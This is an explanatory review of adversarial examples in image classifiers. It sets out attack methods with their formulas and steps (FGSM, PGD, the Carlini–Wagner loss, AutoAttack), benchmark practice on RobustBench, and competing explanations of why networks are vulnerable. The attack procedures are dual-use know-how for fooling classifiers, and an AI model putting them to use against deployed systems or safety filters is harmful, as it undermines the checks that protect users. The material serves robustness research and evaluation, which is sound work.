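# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: the limits of scale, black-box attacks and defences

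## What an adversarial example is and how one is computed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known one, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added. The pattern changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, from "panda" to "gibbon". It moved the colour values by 0.007 on the network's own scale, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduce the original and altered pictures side by side, and the panda looks the same in both.

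Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested the common assumption that a network which recognises an object will still recognise it after an imperceptible change to the picture. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make a trained network give a wrong label, and they found one for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, an early network for photographs, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

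On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made the images hardly readable. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of the altered images fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data. This later made it possible to attack models whose internals are hidden.

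### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset used in much of this research, contains colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, trucks and deer. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, usually enter a network at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Many experiments also use MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers generally divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1.

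An image x has a correct label y. A network with parameters θ computes a score zⱼ, called a logit, for each class j. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. A loss function measures how wrong the prediction is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y, which is close to zero when p_y is close to 1 and grows as p_y shrinks.

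Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and moves θ in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to x. On CIFAR-10 this gradient, written ∇ₓL, is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes them all in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

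### The formal definition

Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly. In the form that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, the changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if

argmaxⱼ zⱼ(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  and  x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

That is, a wrong class gets the highest score, the perturbation δ stays within a budget ε, and the perturbed image is valid, with all d values between 0 and 1.

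The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, maxᵢ |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, √(Σᵢ δᵢ²). With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by half the full range if the rest stay the same, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each.

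These figures are conventional. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, adopted 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Researchers had settled on such values because the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget, and it may not if the budget is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, an attack no classifier could withstand.

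Neither norm measures human perception well. Rotating a picture a little or shifting its colours can far exceed the budget, yet a person would still have no doubt what it shows. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness within a small ball around each image as necessary but not sufficient.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label t chosen in advance, as with the ostriches. Some targets are harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

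An attack's success also depends on the attacker's access to the model under attack (the victim model). In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a query attack, the attacker can only send images to the victim and read its answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the images on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect, and then tries them on the victim. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of this access on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. An attack with seven gradient steps and a budget of 8/255 cut its accuracy to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% when the gradients came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy that had only had ordinary training.

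### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack is easiest to follow on a classifier without any layers. Suppose that the model computes a single score w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ and chooses between two classes according to whether the score is above or below some threshold. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may choose every δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε, and the term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation for raising the score is thus

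δ = ε · sign(w),

and it raises the score by ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|, or ε‖w‖₁. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker subtracts δ.

If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 8/255, each value contributes only 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.0003 to the change in score. With the computed perturbation, all the contributions have the same sign and add up to about 0.96. If the signs of the perturbation were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical size of their sum would be 0.0003 × √3072, or about 0.017. The computed perturbation is therefore √3072, or about 55, times as effective as random noise of the same size. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the ratio would be about 388. This is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' results on the digits, where heavy noise did less damage than a slight but well-chosen change.

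A deep network is not a linear function of its input. Over a short distance, though, its loss is roughly linear, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL·δ, and the gradient then plays the part of w. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version as a single step of gradient descent on the loss for the target label t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). The formula replaces the correct label y with t and has a minus sign before ε because the attacker is lowering the loss for t rather than raising the loss for y.

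For logistic regression, which is linear up to its final squashing function, FGSM is exact: no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. A quarter of the full range is a large budget for photographs, but these digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily. On a deeper network for all ten digits, where FGSM is only approximate, the same budget produced errors on 89.4% of the test images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Whether this near-linear behaviour also explains why adversarial examples exist is more disputed.

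### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on one gradient, taken at the original image. By the time the image has moved the full distance ε, the gradient there may point elsewhere. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the journey in short stages and computes a new gradient at each. Its update formula is

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y)) ),

where k counts the steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, an operation that returns a point to the nearest allowed image. For an ℓ∞ budget the attack runs as follows.

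1. Choose a random starting point x⁰ within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip every value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to that limit, and clip anything below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, and if need be start again from another random point.

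For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2. Suppose a colour value was 100 in the original image and the random start moved it to 105. If its gradient stays positive, it goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. With an ℓ2 budget the loop is the same, except that each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ as a whole when its length exceeds the budget.

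The extra steps make the attack stronger. On the resistant network above, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. More restarts help too. On a similar network for MNIST digits, Mądry and colleagues reduced accuracy from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and twenty starts.

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and they built adversarial training (covered in its own section) around the same loop. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. However, the conjecture did not hold in general, partly because of the loss function.

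### The Carlini–Wagner loss

PGD fixes the budget and raises the loss as far as it can. An attack can instead fix the wrong label t and minimise the change δ. Szegedy and colleagues originally posed the problem this way, minimising ‖δ‖₂ subject to the classifier labelling x + δ as t and x + δ being a valid image. An optimiser cannot work directly with the label condition, because the label changes in jumps and gives no slope to follow. They therefore replaced that condition with the cross-entropy loss, weighted against the size of the change.

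Carlini and Wagner compared seven replacements. The one they settled on works with the logits, before the softmax:

g(x′) = max( max{zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The inner difference is the lead that the best other class has over the target. It is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the target has the highest score. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target must get before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0, any lead is enough, while a larger κ yields examples that the network misclassifies with confidence. The full attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), using a binary search over twenty values of c to balance the size of the change against the success of the attack. To keep the image valid, Carlini and Wagner write each value as ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can vary uᵢ freely.

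On MNIST, with random targets, both losses always succeeded, but the average ℓ2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit difference. Carlini and Wagner attribute this gap to the gradient of the cross-entropy objective, which averaged around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about ½ near the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the optimiser moves towards the wrong label without keeping the change small.

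Their perturbations were so small that rounding pixel values to the whole numbers stored in an image file could undo them, a problem earlier work had mostly ignored. They rounded every result, repaired it where necessary with a greedy search that changed one value at a time, and counted only the images that still fooled the classifier. In one extreme case, they still changed the answer of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

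The same idea can be used in PGD. The untargeted version of the loss is max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} − z_y, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, and it is positive exactly when the classifier errs. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD with this loss reduced accuracy to 46.8%, close to the 45.8% it reached with cross-entropy. For some other models, the choice of loss has a much larger effect on the measured accuracy.

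### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced the failures of PGD to two main causes. One is the fixed step size. The loss tends to level off after a few steps, and the result depends heavily on an α that somebody has to pick by hand. The other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

(p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ.

If the network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, then p_y − 1 and every other pᵢ are almost zero, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not change the image. Large logits are enough to cause this. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 does not change the classifier's decisions, but it can make the attack fail. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack on its cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.67%, which suggests near-perfect robustness,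 but a fuller set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

Their remedy for the step size is Auto-PGD. It begins with steps of 2ε and, at preset checkpoints, halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss or if the best loss so far has stalled. After each halving it resumes from the best point found. Their remedy for the loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

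where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and the third-largest logit. The numerator is the Carlini–Wagner difference. Dividing by another difference of logits cancels any common scale, so inflated logits no longer matter.

AutoAttack combines these pieces with two older attacks and leaves the user nothing to tune:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
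3. The FAB attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation instead of maximising a loss within the budget, again for 100 steps and nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust if all four fail. The attacks are deliberately varied because one can succeed where another fails. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of the images correctly classified, while the DLR version left none. On another, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, the DLR version reduced it to 32.34%, and the random search, which has no access to gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

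Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, and one MNIST defence fell from a published 64.25% to zero.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It is hard to measure because there are too many perturbations to try. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the image. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so in practice no exact method will stay fast as networks grow.

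An attack tests only some of the points in this space, though it chooses them cleverly. If it finds an adversarial example, the classifier is not robust on that image. If it fails, there may still be an example that a better attack would have found. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains that the share of images on which the attacks fail is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy. Stronger attacks lower this estimate towards the true value, while a weak or badly tuned attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, though often a loose one.

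Weak attacks can make a model look far more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of another, had cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. One model Croce and Hein tested had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues later restarted Square Attack thirty times on the same model instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Square Attack, a random search, had already beaten the attacks with full access to the gradients. This was a warning sign, because it should not happen if the gradients are useful. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient-based attacks by more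 than 0.2 points.

### What RobustBench admits and excludes

Robust accuracy depends so much on the attack that comparing figures from two papers means little unless both used the same one. RobustBench provides a common test. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model, with full white-box access and at the fixed budgets given above, and publish both clean and robust accuracy. RobustBench aims to report the lowest robust accuracy found for each model, so the leaderboard also shows any lower figures from outside attacks, and it invites attacks designed against particular entries.

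Croce and colleagues admit a classifier only if their standard test can evaluate it reliably. Its gradients with respect to the input must generally be non-zero, it must give the same output every time for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. A model that rounds its input coarsely has zero gradients almost everywhere, which disables most of AutoAttack. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and it also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because the model's answer for one image can vary between runs. An inner optimisation loop makes backpropagation impractical or extremely demanding in computation. In their experience, defences with these features and no formal proof mostly hinder the attack without making the model much more robust. Each entry must also include a public paper and the trained model, although the maintainers may list an entry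 as unverified until they receive the model.

The leaderboard's rules exclude whole families of defences, including many that clean up an image by a random or iterative process before classifying it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, so a model's absence from it is not evidence of weakness. Most of the remaining defences use adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models, with 98 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, 20 for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 38 for CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and 30 for ImageNet.

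For comparison, the model collection that Croce and colleagues maintain alongside the leaderboard includes an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10. It classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

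## Why small perturbations change a network's answer

The near-linear behaviour of networks explains how many tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer, but not why training leaves a network so sensitive to directions that mean nothing to a person. Researchers have proposed explanations based on patterns in the data, how networks store information, and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. None is generally accepted, and several could be true at once.

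### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that an adversarial example need not be a malfunction. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. For example, a texture might be on average 2 brightness levels stronger in photos of cats than of dogs. The texture is a real clue, but an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels can erase it from a cat photo and add it to a dog photo.

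In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min_{‖δ‖≤ε} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment to show that such features exist in real photographs and that networks learn from them.

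1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave each training image a new target class and perturbed the image slightly, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the classifier answered with that class.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class, so that a person would see, for instance, a dog labelled "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images.
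5. They tested the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

When they chose the target classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% using the original data.

A harder version used a fixed rule that labelled every dog a "frog", every frog a "horse" and so on. What a person sees in these images perfectly predicts the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would call the dogs in the test set frogs and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns the attack had added. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

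Ilyas and colleagues also derived the cause mathematically for two classes that have Gaussian distributions with different means. The best classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the data, while the attacker's limit is set in ordinary distance. If the class means differ by 0.04 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.01, that direction separates the classes almost perfectly, but a shift of only 0.04 along it moves a typical example of one class to the mean of the other. They proved that, for a given total spread, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions. Training against an attacker makes the classifier treat the narrow directions as wider and so rely on them less.

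In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image x, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network, then gave it x's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

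How much robustness this gives depends on the size of the perturbation. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the network trained on the "robust" images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% against perturbations of up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. The adversarially trained original kept 61.6% at 8/255. They concluded that the new network had gone back to using fragile features. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that this could happen because some small patterns that look meaningless by themselves are entangled with the larger patterns that people recognise. If so, no one can cleanly separate a dataset into robust and fragile parts.

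### Some adversarial examples are bugs

Gabriel Goh raised one objection in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). A perturbation towards "frog" may add a trace of the robust features that make a frog look like a frog, and the new network could learn from them. Goh showed that this leakage can account for a little of the accuracy in the version with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the version with the fixed rule guards against it, because its robust features point strongly to the wrong class.

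Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. The method uses the attacked network f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained separately for the same task. It minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

so the perturbation has to make f answer with the target class t while the other networks keep the correct answer y. These examples fooled f 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the target label on only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with the fixed rule and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With images from ordinary PGD, the new network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly. With the specially built ones it managed 2.5%, and it gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, as one would expect of a network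 that had learned only what a person sees.

Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise even when the data contain no fragile clues. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands perturbations of up to 0.9 per value on this task. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of them. A perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so it evidently became fragile by fitting the wrong labels.

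Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results, having already allowed for other causes in their paper. They answered that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as useful non-robust features exist. Their formal definition of such features is harder to defend. Nakkiran considers it vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition is looser than what their experiments capture. Their experiments with mislabelled images are therefore much better evidence for their view than their theory is.

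Whether bugs matter in practice depends on how often ordinary attacks find them. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of an attacked CIFAR-10 network and measured how far a perturbation moved the copies' average answer. To get a score, they divided this by the typical distance between the answers to unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed something all the networks use, while a score near 0 means it exploited a flaw in one network. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful examples scored below 0.1, falling to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Nearly all the examples that PGD finds at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, therefore seem to work through shared features.

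The two kinds also behave differently. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured ordinary PGD examples, the attacked network still gave the target label for 95.1% of them. For examples built by Nakkiran's method, it returned to the correct label in 85.7% of cases. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, reduced the share scoring below 0.1 at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the features more robust, since the average ℓ2 change needed to alter them stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 in an adversarially trained network. The copies had the same architecture and training method as the victim, so what they share may come partly from that rather than from the data.

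### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how the network represents images internally. A layer may need to represent more properties of an image than it has dimensions. The network then gives each property its own direction in the layer, and these directions overlap. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, call this superposition. They also call the properties features, but here the word means any property the network represents, fragile or not.

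Suppose that a layer outputs m numbers and has to record M features, with M larger than m. Each feature j has a direction vⱼ of length 1, and the layer's output is h = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the strength of feature j in the image. No more than m directions can be at right angles to one another. When a later layer reads off feature j, it gets

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ).

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Most features are absent from any given natural image, so most of the aᵢ are zero and the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features at once, choosing their signs so that they all push the reading in the same direction. If 100 features each overlap with the target's direction by 0.1, raising each of them by only 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target's reading.

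Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* on an artificial task where they could control the overlap. The input consisted of k blocks of numbers, and the correct class was the block with the largest total. A linear network had to pass the input through m hidden values before scoring the k classes. Unlike with photographs, they could compute the true class after any perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the true class.

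For such a network the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning class a into class b is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where W maps the input to the hidden values and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. A block of the input that has nothing to do with either class still gets a perturbation if its direction overlaps with w_b − w_a. The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since in a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients anyway.

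The control experiment is more persuasive. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network arranged the classes at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attacks failed at every perturbation size tested. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the hidden layer the same size and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's part of the input.

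They then tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a bottleneck of m values before the final layer. For each successful attack, they looked at the classes that were neither the original answer nor the new one. They compared the perturbation's effect on the scores of these classes with the effect predicted from the overlap of the class directions. An attack that changed the answer from "truck" to "car", for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with m = 2 but only 0.16 with m = 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with m = 20 to 0.34 with m = 100.

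Even without an explicit bottleneck, stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But these correlations describe the form that attacks take, not how much of a network's vulnerability comes from interference. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions for ten classes, where interference explained little of their form.

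Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. In the artificial task, compression alone created adversarial examples, and removing it eliminated them. But an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in a network with spare capacity that may be a weakness other than superposition. Nakkiran's black and white squares seem to be such a case, because they give a network almost nothing to store.

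Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when each feature is rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the amount of packing, apart from a dip where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the packing. In one pair of networks, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference between features of the robust one. However, these networks do not classify anything, so vulnerability here means a larger reconstruction error.

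Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a real classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated an average of 351 dictionary features, against 126 for unaltered images. Both results fit the theory, but a robust network's activations could also be easier to rebuild because the network has discarded detail. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet vary superposition in a real classifier to test the effect on robustness.

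### Concentration of measure

Some theorists have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, whatever the network. Their arguments rest on concentration of measure. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, if a region fills at least half of the volume, almost every point lies very close to it. A classifier that divides the cube among several classes normally gives each class less than half. The region outside any such class therefore fills more than half of the cube, and most points inside the class are a short distance from it.

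Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate it as follows. Images are points in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. Class i has a probability density that never exceeds Uᵢ, and the classifier assigns class i less than half of the cube. Then a random image of class i is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

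1 − Uᵢ · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, Uᵢ = 1, and ε = 1 gives a probability of at least 99.3%. The formula does not contain the number of dimensions n, so the same bound holds for images of any size, but a perturbation of length 1 can be fainter in a larger image because it is spread over more values. If spread evenly, it changes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6 brightness levels, and each of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by about 0.7 of a level.

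Other results of this kind make different assumptions. Gilmer and colleagues found that even an optimal classifier of points on concentric spheres has adversarial examples. Fawzi and colleagues proved that when a smooth function generates images from Gaussian noise, every classifier of those images is vulnerable. Their generality is also a reason for suspicion of these theorems. If natural images met the assumptions of Shafahi and colleagues, human vision would be just as vulnerable, since the theorem applies to any way of dividing the cube into classes.

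The theorem's assumption that the density is limited is doubtful. Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all its images lie in a part of the cube whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. The density in that part must then grow exponentially, and so must Uᵢ, which makes the theorem's lower bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. Localisation alone does not ensure robustness, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

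Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether image classes are localised, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images grouped by the program that made them. They drew the tightest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. If λ stays above zero as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially. Between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for the seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for the food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generated images. Even at λ = 0.80, the box around a class of 32 × 32 images has only about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. With values like these, the theorem's bound is negative at any realistic perturbation size.

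The exact volumes are not very reliable. The seed and food datasets have only 300 and 500 original images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered them to produce at least 30,000. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of all such photographs. A box around so few originals may well be too small, but the margin is so large that the conclusion about the theorem probably still holds.

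If its assumptions fail, the theorem does not show whether larger images are easier to attack, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured it. They reduced the same high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained four kinds of network at every size, each with no defence and with three different defences. This gave 192 networks over the three datasets. For each network they found the mean squared change per value at which 90% of the attacks succeeded, and they then compared the most robust network at each size. On the food photographs the required change fell from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ at 400, or from about 4.5 brightness levels per value to 1.9. The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 15 on the seeds and over 20 on the generated images.

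These figures measure the change per value, and an image 400 pixels on a side has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels on a side. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation rises on all three datasets, from about 2.0 to 5.2 on the food photographs and from 2.9 to 4.6 and 0.9 to 1.2 on the other two. Larger images thus allow fainter perturbations, but the total length would stay constant if the theorem's bound described what happens in practice.

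Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved a similar result for targeted attacks. Under the same limit on density, and if every class keeps some minimum share of the cube, the extra change needed to produce a chosen wrong label becomes negligible as n grows. In their experiments on food images, the mean squared change for a targeted attack was 3.56 times that for an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.63 times at 400. On the generated images, the ratio fell at first and then rose to 3.90. They leave open whether geometry, the distribution of real images or network design causes these trends.

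### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues shift attention from the number of input values to the set of images that a network accepts as examples of a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as

{ x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

the set of all possible images to which the network assigns class c with more than 90% confidence. If this set spreads through nearly all of image space, they argue, then any photograph of a dog must lie close to something the network would confidently call a cat.

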